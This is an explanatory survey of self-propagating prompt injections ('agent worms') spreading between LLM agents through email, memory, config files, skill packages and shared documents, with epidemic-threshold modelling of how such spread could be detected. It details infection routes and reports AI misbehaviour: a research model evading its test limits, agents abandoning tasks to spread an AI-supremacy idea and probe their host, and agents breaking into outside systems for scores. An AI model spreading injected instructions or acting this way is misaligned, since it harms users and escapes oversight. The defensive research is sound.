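# Detecting self-propagating prompt injections among networked LLM agents from how they spread

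## Prompt injection that spreads, and two ways to look for it

A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its user had given them. Some prompt injections also make the system pass the instructions on to other AI systems. Security researchers compare these self-propagating prompt injections to computer worms, so this section calls them "agent worms". A defender can look for an agent worm by searching messages and files for malicious instructions, or by tracking who passed something to whom, when, and how far it spread, without examining the text. Epidemiologists have long tracked outbreaks this way, plotting cases and tracing contacts before anyone had identified the germ. Whether the method would also work on networks of language models depends a good deal on how those systems read, store and send information.

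### Agents, tools and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools, such as an email account, a file system or a chat channel. The model only writes text. When it writes a tool request in the agreed format, the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such agent, which views web pages, clicks and types in the user's browser.

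A prompt is the text that a model receives. An agent's prompt usually combines text from the developer, the user, and whatever the agent has opened. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) contrasts early systems, in which one person talked to one AI, with current products, where a conversation may contain content from many sources, including the open internet.

Retrieval and persistent memory add text from still more authors to the prompt, some of it written long before. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the current request and pastes them into the prompt. An email assistant may therefore answer a question on Friday using a stranger's message that arrived on Monday. Persistent memory is a file or database in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions. In the agent framework that *AgentWorm* (2026) examined, the software starts every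 session by loading certain files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that govern everything after them. The agent can edit one of those files. The model treats any directive in that file as authoritative from then on and does not check again whether it is legitimate.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained prompt injection by comparing it with an older weakness, SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input separate so that the database engine can never interpret the input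 as a command.

A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The model predicts the next token from the sequence so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, the tool may follow that instruction.

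Developers have tried to add the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) mentions structured queries, which are meant to put instructions and data in separate channels, and instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to prefer privileged instructions to untrusted content. Models generally favour their system-level instructions, but sophisticated injections still succeed.

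Prompt injections succeed less often than they used to. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a sixfold drop in failures on one of its prompt-injection benchmarks for GPT-5.6 Sol, its most robust model at the time. Half a year earlier, Fortune (2025) had quoted the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C also doubts that it will ever have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Failures can become rare without becoming impossible, and how rare they must be to stop a worm depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches.

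### An injection followed over two hops

Suppose three volunteers run a village hall, each with an email assistant. Ana handles enquiries, Ben keeps the calendar and Chloe looks after the money. A prankster emails Ana to ask about hiring the hall. The prankster has hidden an instruction in the message for any assistant that reads it to end its next email with a joke about penguins and include the original message in full.

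Ana's assistant sends Ben the usual two-line summary and asks whether the date is free, but it also adds a penguin joke and a full copy of the prankster's message. Ben's assistant reads this email, follows the hidden instruction too, and writes to Chloe about the price, adding another joke and another copy of the message. When Chloe's assistant reads that email, it is compromised in the same way, so the prankster has reached three agents with one email.

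All three assistants are now infected agents, meaning they have taken up the injected instructions and can pass them on. Published studies use different tests for infection, so their counts are not always comparable. The emails are the carriers here, though a shared document or a memory file could also have been one. A hop is one successful transmission to a new agent. After reaching Ana's assistant, the instructions made two hops, first to Ben's assistant and then to Chloe's.

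An injection that gets copied does not always spread. An agent may repeat the hidden instruction in an email that no other agent reads, or that another agent reads and ignores. OpenAI's most recent finding concerns copying. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GPT-Red, the company's automated system for discovering weaknesses in its models, found injections that made an agent carry out a hostile task and also copy the injection into an email, a file, a code comment or a Slack message. All the tool calls were simulated, and OpenAI's published examples show a single agent reproducing the text, without a second agent picking it up. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that no real-world case was known when OpenAI published the finding in late September. Academic experiments have produced longer chains, beginning with the Morris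 II worm of 2024.

### How an agent worm differs from other worms

Morris II is named after a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released on 2 November 1988. *The rise of Moltbook* (Edwards, 2026) recounts that the program infected roughly 10 percent of the computers on the early internet within 24 hours by exploiting flaws in Unix systems that administrators knew about and had not bothered to patch. A conventional worm like this one is software that gets into a machine through a defect in other software, and it can no longer use that defect once someone has repaired it.

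Cross notes that an agent worm consists of natural-language instructions that a model follows, with no bytecode and no exploit of a network protocol, and that OpenAI's report names no flaw in the tools. The email program in the village hall worked correctly, and so did the assistants, in the sense that they read a message and acted on it. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* attributes both agent worms and older Unix worms to the same problem, "data overlapping with control". The comparison is fair, but a programmer can fix a particular overlap in a Unix program, while the overlap is part of how a language model runs.

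News reports also use "AI worm" for a program that uses a freely available language model to hack devices and spread between them. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes a prototype that researchers presented in June 2026 and kept inside an isolated virtual environment. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who was not directly involved in the study, told Mogensen that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one can learn. The model takes over decisions that human hackers traditionally made, though Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, found that not all experts consider this a reason to panic.

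Such an AI-driven worm uses a model to attack other machines, which may be ordinary computers with no AI on them. An agent worm hijacks the models themselves and uses them to spread. This difference affects detection, because a program that breaks into machines has to make connections that their owners never intended, whereas an agent worm can travel entirely through email accounts, folders and chat channels that the agents have permission to use and use every day.

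### Reading the text or following the spread

Payload inspection reads the content of a message, file or memory to judge whether it is malicious. Most current defences that try to catch injections work this way. OpenAI runs automated monitors that identify and block prompt injections, and says it can update them rapidly when it uncovers a new attack. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for self-replicating prompts. PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry lists three defences: guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs, guidelines that instruct the model to produce safer output, and alignment training. None of these defences uses the route by which a text arrived.

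An attacker can evade a monitor that reads the text by rewording the injection. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". A language-model monitor can do better because it can respond to meaning as well as wording, but an attacker can keep rewriting until something gets past it.

However, rewriting can also weaken a worm. In one variant of the worm in *AgentWorm*, infected agents composed the message afresh instead of copying it. This made the messages hard to catch by exact matching, but it also degraded the instructions from one agent to the next, which limited how far the worm could spread unaided. An attacker who wants to infect a long chain of agents needs text that evades the filter and keeps its instructions intact as it spreads.

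Spread-based detection uses who passed something to whom, and when, instead of what it said. This is appealing because a self-propagating injection has to spread however it is worded. The prankster could replace the penguins with limericks, write in Portuguese or put the instruction in a picture, but the injection would still have to get from Ana's assistant to Ben's and from Ben's to Chloe's. An injection that doesn't spread may still do a great deal of harm, but it is not an outbreak. The method also needs no access to message contents, which is useful when they are private or encrypted.

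Spread-based detection could supplement payload inspection but could hardly replace it. A prompt injection that steals one person's bank statements and goes no further leaves no pattern of spread to find, and even a real worm must infect an agent before there is any transmission to observe.

### Four premises

The argument for spread-based detection rests on four claims. Each could fail while the others held.

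1. Spreading makes agents pass on things that they otherwise would not. In its strong form this means extra messages or new recipients, and in its weak form only extra content in a message that was going out anyway. Morris II had both. In accounts that Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes, one version rode inside replies to email, while another used an image to make the assistant forward the message to further people. The village hall is a weak case. Ana's assistant would have written to Ben that morning whatever the prankster did, and a detector that counted recipients would have found nothing odd.

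2. This leaves a record that does not depend on wording. For email the record largely exists already, since mail servers keep the sender, the recipient and the time. For shared files and memory somebody has to create it. David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, including tool use and calls to other programs, and possibly the model's full input and output. The logs would have to cover reading as well as writing. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* found that read operations can be more dangerous than write operations in systems built on language models, and a record of outgoing messages alone would omit the moment at which an agent took the instructions in.

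3. The record differs from that of ordinary sharing. People forward newsletters, reply to everyone and send the same form to forty colleagues. Many email programs quote the original message beneath a reply by default, so that even a complete copy proves little. Agents that hand tasks to one another form chains as a matter of course. What counts here is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. If a company's agents exchange a million harmless messages a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff have a thousand false alarms to look into before the evening.

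4. The difference shows early enough to act on. A pattern takes several transmissions to form, and the agents in those transmissions have by then caught the infection. Stopping the rest takes time too. An OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how much, although it involved no worm: an internal research model got around the limits of its test environment and communicated with an outside chatbot. By 杨's account, monitoring picked this up within 15 minutes, and the run ended in just under three hours. Assistants that answer each email within a minute could make well over a hundred hops in that time.

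## Published demonstrations of instructions spreading between agents

Researchers' knowledge of how agent worms travel comes from experiments. Since 2024, several groups have set up small networks of agents, infected one and watched whether the others adopted its instructions. The instructions travelled in emails, chat messages, configuration files and task lists, each of which leaves different traces. The tests for infection also differed. Under one, an agent counted as infected only if it stored the instructions, carried them out and sent them on, while another was based on signs in the agent's notes that it had taken up a cause.

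### Email and retrieval

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced Morris II, which attacked email assistants. In their abstract, reproduced on Schneier on Security, they describe it as the first worm designed for networks of applications built on generative AI. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that they tested it on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and LLaVA, an open-source model that reads images as well as text.

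TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes how the worm spread through replies and forwarding. In the reply route, a poisoned email had no effect until the recipient went to write a reply. The assistant then retrieved the email from stored messages as background for its draft, the draft repeated the hidden instructions, and the reply carried them to another inbox. In the forwarding route, the worm could spread without waiting for a reply. The model's response to the poisoned message prompted the assistant to send the worm to new recipients, whose assistants did the same at once. In the researchers' tests, the worm stole social security numbers and credit card details.

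A detector that counts recipients would have a fair chance of catching injections that spread by forwarding, which produces unsolicited email, but hardly any chance of catching those that spread through replies, which go to people who are already corresponding.

Later researchers regard Morris II as a limited demonstration. *AgentWorm* notes that its assistants were simplified programs in an isolated test environment and that the worm never gained lasting control of them. It also describes the transmission as limited to a single hop, ending once the assistant stops retrieving the poisoned email. This account may understate what Morris II achieved, since *AgentWorm* was arguing for its own novelty and TechRadar describes newly infected hosts passing the worm on.

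Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that when a worm relies on retrieval, the memory stores incoming text word for word. The architecture copies the instructions, so no agent has to adopt them as its own.

### Messages between agents

Many systems divide a job among several agents that report directly to one another. Lee and Tiwari studied such systems in *Prompt Infection* (2024). A malicious prompt that reached one agent made that agent repeat it in its output, which another agent then received as input. The infection spread even when the agents did not share all their communications.

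Infections in a pipeline are hard to detect from how they spread. The agents pass their work along in a fixed order, so an infected pipeline can send the same number of messages over the same links as a healthy one, with only the content and perhaps the length of the messages changed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues mention two further kinds of transmission, which would be hard for different detectors to catch. In the first, a string of text forces a model to reproduce it as soon as it enters the prompt. Such strings spread well, but an agent that can only repeat a string can't do its job, so its owner will probably notice. Weckbecker and colleagues studied the second kind, in which an infected agent shifts the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. Payload inspection might find no instruction in those messages.

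### Configuration files

*AgentWorm*, first circulated in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer. The agent can use the command line, a web browser and more than 50 messaging platforms. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active instances in April 2026, by the project's own count. The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, connected only through a relay that imitated chat channels.

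An infected agent in this experiment keeps the instructions in its operating manual, a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, and spreads them through its posts to shared channels. A post can link to a web page that the attacker controls, recommend a skill package (an add-on from a public marketplace) or contain the text itself. In one recorded run, an infected agent called Alice welcomed a newcomer, Bob, and offered setup steps, which Bob copied into its manual. When a third agent, Carol, joined the channel, Bob greeted Carol with the same steps, just under two minutes after Alice's message.

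A trial succeeded only if it met three conditions. The target's manual had to contain the instructions. After a restart, the target had to carry out the attacker's command, leaving a file on the disk as proof. It then had to include the instructions in its answer to a harmless request that the researchers sent in a new channel. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of three routes, three harmful commands and five models, and 63 percent of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

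An agent that meets the last condition has sent the instructions out, whether or not another agent took them up. To measure onward infection, the researchers ran a separate set of 90 chains, each at most five hops long.

| Route | Successful trials, all five models | Successful trials, Minimax-M2.5 | Successful trials, Kimi-K2.5 | Mean chain length (limit of 5 hops) | Success rate per hop in the chains |
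|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 66% | 37% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Skill package | 82% | 91% | 53% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Text pasted into a message | 55% | 96% | 31% | 3.0 | 74% |

The chains ran on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the most compliant of the five. Pasted text worked in 96 percent of single trials but spread across only 74 percent of hops in the chains, because each agent reworded it and the instructions grew vaguer. A web page or skill package does not degrade this way, since every new agent fetches the same file. Links succeeded more often per hop than in single trials, presumably because an agent can relay an infection without running the attacker's command.

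These chain lengths are hard to generalize to other networks. A less compliant model would probably have produced shorter chains. But a mean of 4.8 hops implies that most of the skill-package chains reached the limit of five, and nobody knows how much further they would have gone without the limit.

The skill-package route is also a reason to log downloads as well as messages. The message between two agents contains only a recommendation, and the instructions arrive in a download from the marketplace. A defender who logged only messages would see agents recommending an add-on to each other, which they also do when there is no attack.

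Resistance varied considerably between models, and for a given model it could also depend on the route of attack. The overall success rate was 84 percent on Minimax-M2.5, 78 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2, 56 percent on both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40 percent on Kimi-K2.5. On GLM-5, attacks succeeded in 39 percent of trials with pasted text and 90 percent with skill packages. A network whose agents run on different models may therefore slow a worm along some links but not others.

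An agent infected by the worm could talk to its target for up to eight turns and, if it failed, start again up to twice. These retries raised the success rate from 54 percent at the first attempt to 78 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 22 to 40 percent on Kimi-K2.5. One infection could therefore involve up to 24 turns of conversation, and failed attempts would also leave this traffic behind.

A defender who watched only for damage would miss some infected agents. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the instructions into its manual in 65 percent of trials and passed them on in 55 percent, but it ran the attacker's command in only 48 percent because it often refused the command after restarting. *AgentWorm* calls agents that spread the worm without running its command "asymptomatic carriers".

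In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the instructions were still in its manual after every restart. An agent like this stays infectious until someone removes the instructions, and the paper's projection of an epidemic across all 40,000 instances depends on this.

An adapted version of the worm also infected Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, at rates comparable to those on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the public OpenClaw configurations the researchers surveyed had the critical controls switched on.

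### Files that agents re-read on a schedule

Some frameworks periodically wake an agent to check a file of pending tasks, so it can work while its owner is away. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, examined worms that use such files. An agent reads a hostile message in a channel and writes some version of it into the task file. At the next scheduled check, the software puts the file into the model's prompt, and the model follows the instructions and posts them to a shared channel. Other agents read the post and write it into their own task files.

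The infected agent posts to its usual channel and exposes whoever reads it, so it never has to pick a victim. The worm acts when the scheduled job runs, so a log would show an agent that checks its tasks at the usual hour and then reports to the usual channel.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks that combine persistent files with messaging. An automated search of the source code found 31 carriers that an agent could write to and the software would later show to the model. The contents of 26 entered the prompt as if they came from the user, and the contents of the other five entered through the system prompt.

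In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, agents obeyed instructions more often when they appeared in the user's part of the prompt than in the system prompt, even though developers train models to give the system prompt priority. The paper attributes this to models treating text in the user's turn as a command to carry out now and text in the system prompt as background. However, the attack in *AgentWorm* was very successful through the system prompt. The two studies don't settle which position is more dangerous because they share no measure, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports compliance only as "high" and "lower".

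Its most notable result is a three-hop chain that crossed from one framework to another. No human had to click anything after the initial injection, and the researchers did not adapt the worm to each framework. In another test, an agent with few privileges got a more powerful agent to act on its behalf. The paper withholds the frameworks' names, the affected files and the text of the worm because the developers had not yet finished fixing the frameworks. The chain shows that an agent worm can cross between products, but it gives little idea of how often one would succeed, which a defender would need to know to estimate the size of an outbreak.

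A worm that crosses frameworks would also leave evidence scattered across separate logs, because each framework keeps its own, if it keeps any. Each log might show a single infection with no visible source.

### Persuasion between agents

In an August 2026 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic studied "mind viruses", which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to others. Agents spread them openly in conversation, rather than through hidden commands. The concept is slightly broader than a self-propagating prompt injection because a mind virus may have no outside attacker, but both leave the same kind of trail.

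One experiment used a team of six coding agents that took tasks from a shared queue, worked on the same files and could send one another private messages. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt that committed it to a cause and to spreading that cause, and took away all its tools except messaging. Two of the causes, whale welfare and the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two were the supremacy of a particular country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

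Each agent had 30 turns. Before the end, it received a warning that its working context was about to disappear and a last chance to write in its memory file. A language model then graded the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored a 3, which meant that the agent was plainly advocating the cause in its own notes.

The AI-supremacy idea took hold in teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes spread more widely, although DeepSeek V3.2 showed no infection with AI welfare, which the researchers attributed mainly to the model not writing to its memory file. An agent might argue for a cause without recording it in memory and still be counted as uninfected, so the test probably undercounts the agents that could infect others.

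Infected teams behaved conspicuously. In a run about whales, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to interpret sperm-whale clicks and planned to contact marine biologists, but couldn't because they had no email. In the AI-supremacy runs, Gemini 3 Flash agents dropped their assigned work, and some wrote scripts to copy the idea into other files. They also discussed isolating colleagues who had not joined. Truly harmful actions were rare, and agents went as far as sending a command to probe the host system in only one run in 20.

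Most of this spread came directly from the agent that the researchers had infected. When that agent could contact only one other agent, which could then contact the rest, infection rates fell sharply because few ideas spread beyond the second agent. If five agents on a team are infected, one persistent agent may therefore have infected them all directly. The contact graph, which records which agents could contact which others, would help distinguish direct infection from a chain.

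To study longer chains, the researchers paired agents that exchanged messages for one session and then kept only what they had saved to files. The agents were meant to resemble members of a large, loose network such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the idea and contained directions likely to make it spread the idea in its next session. In some runs the idea could change beyond recognition, as long as something likely to be passed on remained.

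In *Mind Viruses*, some ideas were still infecting new agents after as many as ten hops. This can't be compared directly with the five hops in *AgentWorm*, because the two experiments counted hops differently. *Mind Viruses* arranged a fixed number of meetings at every hop and shared them among the newly infected agents, so a chain could continue even if, for example, only one of six meetings led to an infection. An *AgentWorm* chain depended on a single relay from each agent to the next. The ten-hop result shows that an idea can remain infectious over many hops, but the proportion of meetings that led to infection is a better guide to whether it would spread in a real network.

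An agent's existing files affected how ideas spread. Each agent started with OpenClaw's standard personality file, which the software loads into the system prompt. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced the whole file with the new idea. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, and ideas survived among its agents mainly in extra files they created alongside the original. Agents with no task or identity of their own adopted ideas more easily than busy ones.

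The ideas also shared a style, whatever their topic, with recurring talk of consciousness, resonance and persistence, and a lot of science-fiction roleplay. Someone reading the messages might notice this quickly. The researchers do not think an idea needs this style to spread, so a filter that looked for it could miss an idea written more plainly.

Adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's system prompt made the agent almost completely immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, which makes it hard to argue that every small team needs an elaborate monitor. But it is difficult to get people to add the warning. The owners of those public OpenClaw installations had left their sandbox off, even though it stopped a worm completely.

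### What OpenAI found in training

OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* on 25 September 2026. The company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found the injections during adversarial training of GPT-5.6, which exposes the model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. As CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains, OpenAI had added to the attacker's usual goals that an injection must make the model repeat it in an output channel that others could read. Many of the training tasks involved email, calendars and similar services.

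In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The agent's reply quoted the entire email and was ordinary except that it was in Spanish, as the hidden text required.

The two remaining examples would leave clearer traces. In one, a user asked an agent to turn a dataset into a spreadsheet. A fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete the report and copy the attack into a file. In the other, an agent followed a series of seemingly related items in Slack, the workplace chat service, until it drifted from the user's task and forwarded the injected message to a named recipient. CBINEWS calls this a "multi-hop" attack, but a single agent took all the steps, so the term does not refer to hops between agents.

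The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini in the email and spreadsheet cases and GPT-5.5 in the Slack case. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), calls them weaker models, which is fair for GPT-5.4-mini but less so for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now includes self-replicating attacks in training and expects its future models to resist them better. Cross reports that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages outside. An agent that cannot send anything cannot infect another, no matter how easily its model is tricked.

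### Claims of spread in the wild

None of these demonstrations is based on a confirmed outbreak. 凤凰网 quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they published because the type of attack was new, not because it had caused an incident.

At about the same time, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停*, suggested in its headline that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. Its source is Andrew Yang, the former US presidential candidate, who said on CNBC that the head of a laboratory believed models had left self-replicating code on forums and websites during training. People online doubted the remark. The article treats OpenAI's report as support for it, but the report instead describes an attacker that OpenAI built to look for such injections, working with simulated tools.

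The same article describes a test connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents did act together. They coordinated through message boards and broke into an outside company's systems to improve their scores. Nothing in the account suggests that an injection passed between them, but because they had the same goal and could read the same boards, their behavior might look very much like a worm to an outside observer.

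## Reproduction number, threshold and generation interval

An agent worm's reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects, and it mostly determines whether the worm dies out after a few hops or reaches a whole network. Above the threshold of R = 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last, and below it the generations shrink until the outbreak ends. R doesn't measure speed, so epidemiologists pair it with the generation interval, the time between an agent's infection and the infections it causes. With an R of 2, new infections double every generation, which might take a minute among assistants that answer email immediately and a week among assistants that open shared files on Mondays.

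R also depends on when it is measured. In the village hall, Ana's assistant infected Ben's, Ben's infected Chloe's, and Chloe's infected none because no agents were left to infect. Three infected agents caused two infections, an average of 0.67, although the worm infected every agent it could reach. Any finished outbreak that starts from one agent averages less than one, because every infected agent except the first caught the worm from exactly one other. Epidemiologists therefore prefer a value measured early, when nearly everyone is still healthy, which they call the basic reproduction number, R0.

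### The SI, SIS and SIR models

The simplest epidemic models sort a population of N agents into groups and ignore who knows whom. S is the number of susceptible agents, which can catch the infection, and I is the number of infected ones. The infection rate β is the number of others that one infected agent would infect per unit of time if all of them were susceptible. In fact only a fraction S/N of them are, so I infected agents cause βI × S/N new infections per unit of time. In the SI model nothing else happens:

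dI/dt = βI × S/N, with S = N − I

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the number of infected agents, I, changes. At first S/N is close to one, so I grows exponentially. Growth then slows as susceptible agents run out, and eventually every agent is infected. The model has no threshold, because the infection spreads for any β above zero. The SI model suits an infection that nobody removes, like the instructions in *AgentWorm* that survived every restart.

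The SIS model adds recovery. If a share γ of infected agents recovers per unit of time and becomes susceptible again, then

dI/dt = βI × S/N − γI

Early in the outbreak S/N is about one, so the right-hand side is about (β − γ)I and the infection grows only if β/γ > 1. Since an infection lasts 1/γ on average, β/γ is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it recovers, which is R0. Above the threshold, the epidemic settles at the level where recoveries balance new infections. Setting dI/dt to zero gives I = N(1 − γ/β), so an R0 of 2 leaves half the agents infected at any time and an R0 of 20 leaves 95 percent.

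In the SIR model, agents that recover cannot catch the infection again. They join a third group, the removed, whose number is Z below because R already has a meaning:

dS/dt = −βI × S/N

dI/dt = βI × S/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

The SIR model has the same condition for initial growth, but the number of infected agents begins to fall as soon as (β/γ) × S/N drops below one, and the infection eventually dies out for lack of susceptible hosts. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives flu as an example of SIS and mumps as an example of SIR. An agent whose owner only deletes the injected instructions fits the SIS model, since the next poisoned message can infect it again. If the owner also turns on a sandbox that works, SIR fits better.

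### When contacts form a network

Kephart and White were among the first to apply such models to computer viruses, in 1991. Chakrabarti and colleagues recount that Kephart and White split β into the rate b at which a virus crosses a single link and the average number of links per machine, k. An infected machine then infects bk others per unit of time, and the virus spreads if b/γ > 1/k.

The average number of links per agent describes some networks poorly. Suppose one scheduling agent exchanges email with 100 personal assistants, which never write to each other. The scheduler can catch the infection from any assistant and pass it back to all the others, so the infection can persist with b/γ far below the threshold given by the 1991 formula. That formula uses the average, which is just under two links per agent here, and puts the threshold at about 0.5.

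The contact graph gives a better answer. Write it as a matrix A, a square table with a 1 wherever two agents are in contact and a 0 everywhere else, and let p be the probability that a given agent is infected. While all these probabilities are small, each time step changes them roughly as follows:

new p = (1 − γ) × old p + b × (sum of the old p of the agent's contacts)

Repeating this step multiplies the whole list of probabilities by the same matrix again and again. In the long run the list grows or shrinks by the factor 1 − γ + bλ per step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the greatest factor by which A can stretch a list of numbers without changing their proportions. The infection therefore persists if

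b/γ > 1/λ

If every agent has k contacts, λ equals k and the threshold is the same as in the 1991 formula. In the office λ is 10, the square root of 100, so the threshold is 0.1, a fifth of the value calculated from the average number of contacts. Wang and colleagues published this result in 2003, and the 2008 version proves that infections die out exponentially fast below the threshold. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues later showed that the threshold depends on the same eigenvalue in more than 25 models of propagation. The derivation treats the infections of neighbouring agents as independent, but neighbours tend to be infected together. An infected agent therefore wastes attempts on neighbours that are already infected, so the formula can overestimate how easily an infection spreads.

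Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, simulated the SIS model on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, in which most nodes had few links and a handful had enormous numbers. An infection of any strength persisted if the network was large enough, although the threshold is never quite zero because any finite network has a finite λ. Weak infections stayed rare. The networks averaged six links per node, which gives a threshold of 1/6 under the 1991 formula. At an infection-to-recovery ratio of 0.05, less than a third of that threshold, the 2001 paper's own formula predicts that the infection survives on about a quarter of one percent of the nodes.

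In records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000, boot-sector and macro viruses lasted about 14 months on average, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet they never infected more than a tiny fraction of computers and never grew exponentially. An earlier IBM study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), had also found slower than exponential growth and explained it by people exchanging software within small circles. Only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. An agent worm that behaved like these viruses would never produce the steep curve that a monitor might be set to detect.

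### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* uses its trial results in an SIS model of all 40,000 OpenClaw instances. It assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle and infects them at the success rate from the trials, and that owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. With Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, each infected agent causes 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per cycle. With Minimax-M2.5, it causes 5 × 0.84 = 4.2.

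The paper labels the figures 2.0 and 4.2 as R0, but they count infections per cycle, and an infection in this model lasts 20 cycles on average. It reports a separate threshold ratio of 21 to 32, which is closer to R0 in the usual sense. This ratio can be derived from the per-cycle figures. If each infected agent stays infected and infects 2.0 others, the total triples in one cycle, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.099. A loss of 5 percent of infections per cycle corresponds to a continuous rate of −ln 0.95, or 0.0513. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 21.4. For Minimax-M2.5, the growth rate is ln 5.2, or 1.649, and the ratio is 32.1. The SIS formula for the final level then gives 1 − 1/21.4, or 95 percent of agents infected, at the lower end and 97 percent at the upper end, as the paper reports.

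The arithmetic holds, but the conclusions depend heavily on the assumed rates. With five contacts per cycle and 5 percent recovery, a success rate of about 1 percent would be enough to keep the worm going. At 50 percent recovery per cycle, the projection still leaves 37 to 58 percent of agents infected. *AgentWorm* concludes from this that cleanup alone cannot prevent a widespread compromise, but its own equations do not quite support that, because cleaning more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak among agents running Kimi-K2.5, and cleaning more than about 81 percent would end it on Minimax-M2.5. Whether this is feasible depends on the length of a cycle, which the paper doesn't give. A company might manage it if a cycle lasts a day, but owners could hardly do it every minute.

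The paper also gives two times to near saturation on Minimax-M2.5, "approximately 5" cycles in one place and 7 to 8 in another. If one agent is infected at the start and the number infected grows 5.2-fold each cycle, about 3,800 agents are infected after five cycles. That is less than a tenth of the population, so 7 to 8 cycles fits the equations and 5 does not.

The least certain input is the figure of five contacts per cycle, which nobody measured. The trials behind the success rates also allowed long conversations and retries with each target. Real agents may not engage with a worm for that long, let alone five times per cycle, so the estimates may be too high. Leaving asymptomatic carriers out of the success rates pushes the estimates down. Counting all the trials in which Kimi-K2.5 passed the instructions on, 55 percent, would raise its figure from 2.0 to 2.75 infections per cycle.

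### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, the CISPA Helmholtz Center and elsewhere, counted infections in simulated workplaces and households. Each simulated person has an assistant with private files and memory. The assistants cannot message one another and act only when their users ask, so they are connected only through the documents that people exchange.

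Suppose Alice's assistant reads a poisoned report and saves its instructions to memory. Later, Alice asks for a handover note for Bob, and the assistant copies the instructions into it. Bob's assistant reads the note and does the same. In the study's main version, the instructions also tell the assistant to send each new document through the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of them so that the text does not degrade from hop to hop. Between 96 and 100 percent of infected assistants sent at least one document there. The upload is the only unusual event in the chain, since Alice asked for the note and wanted Bob to have it. A company that blocks connections to unknown servers would prevent the upload.

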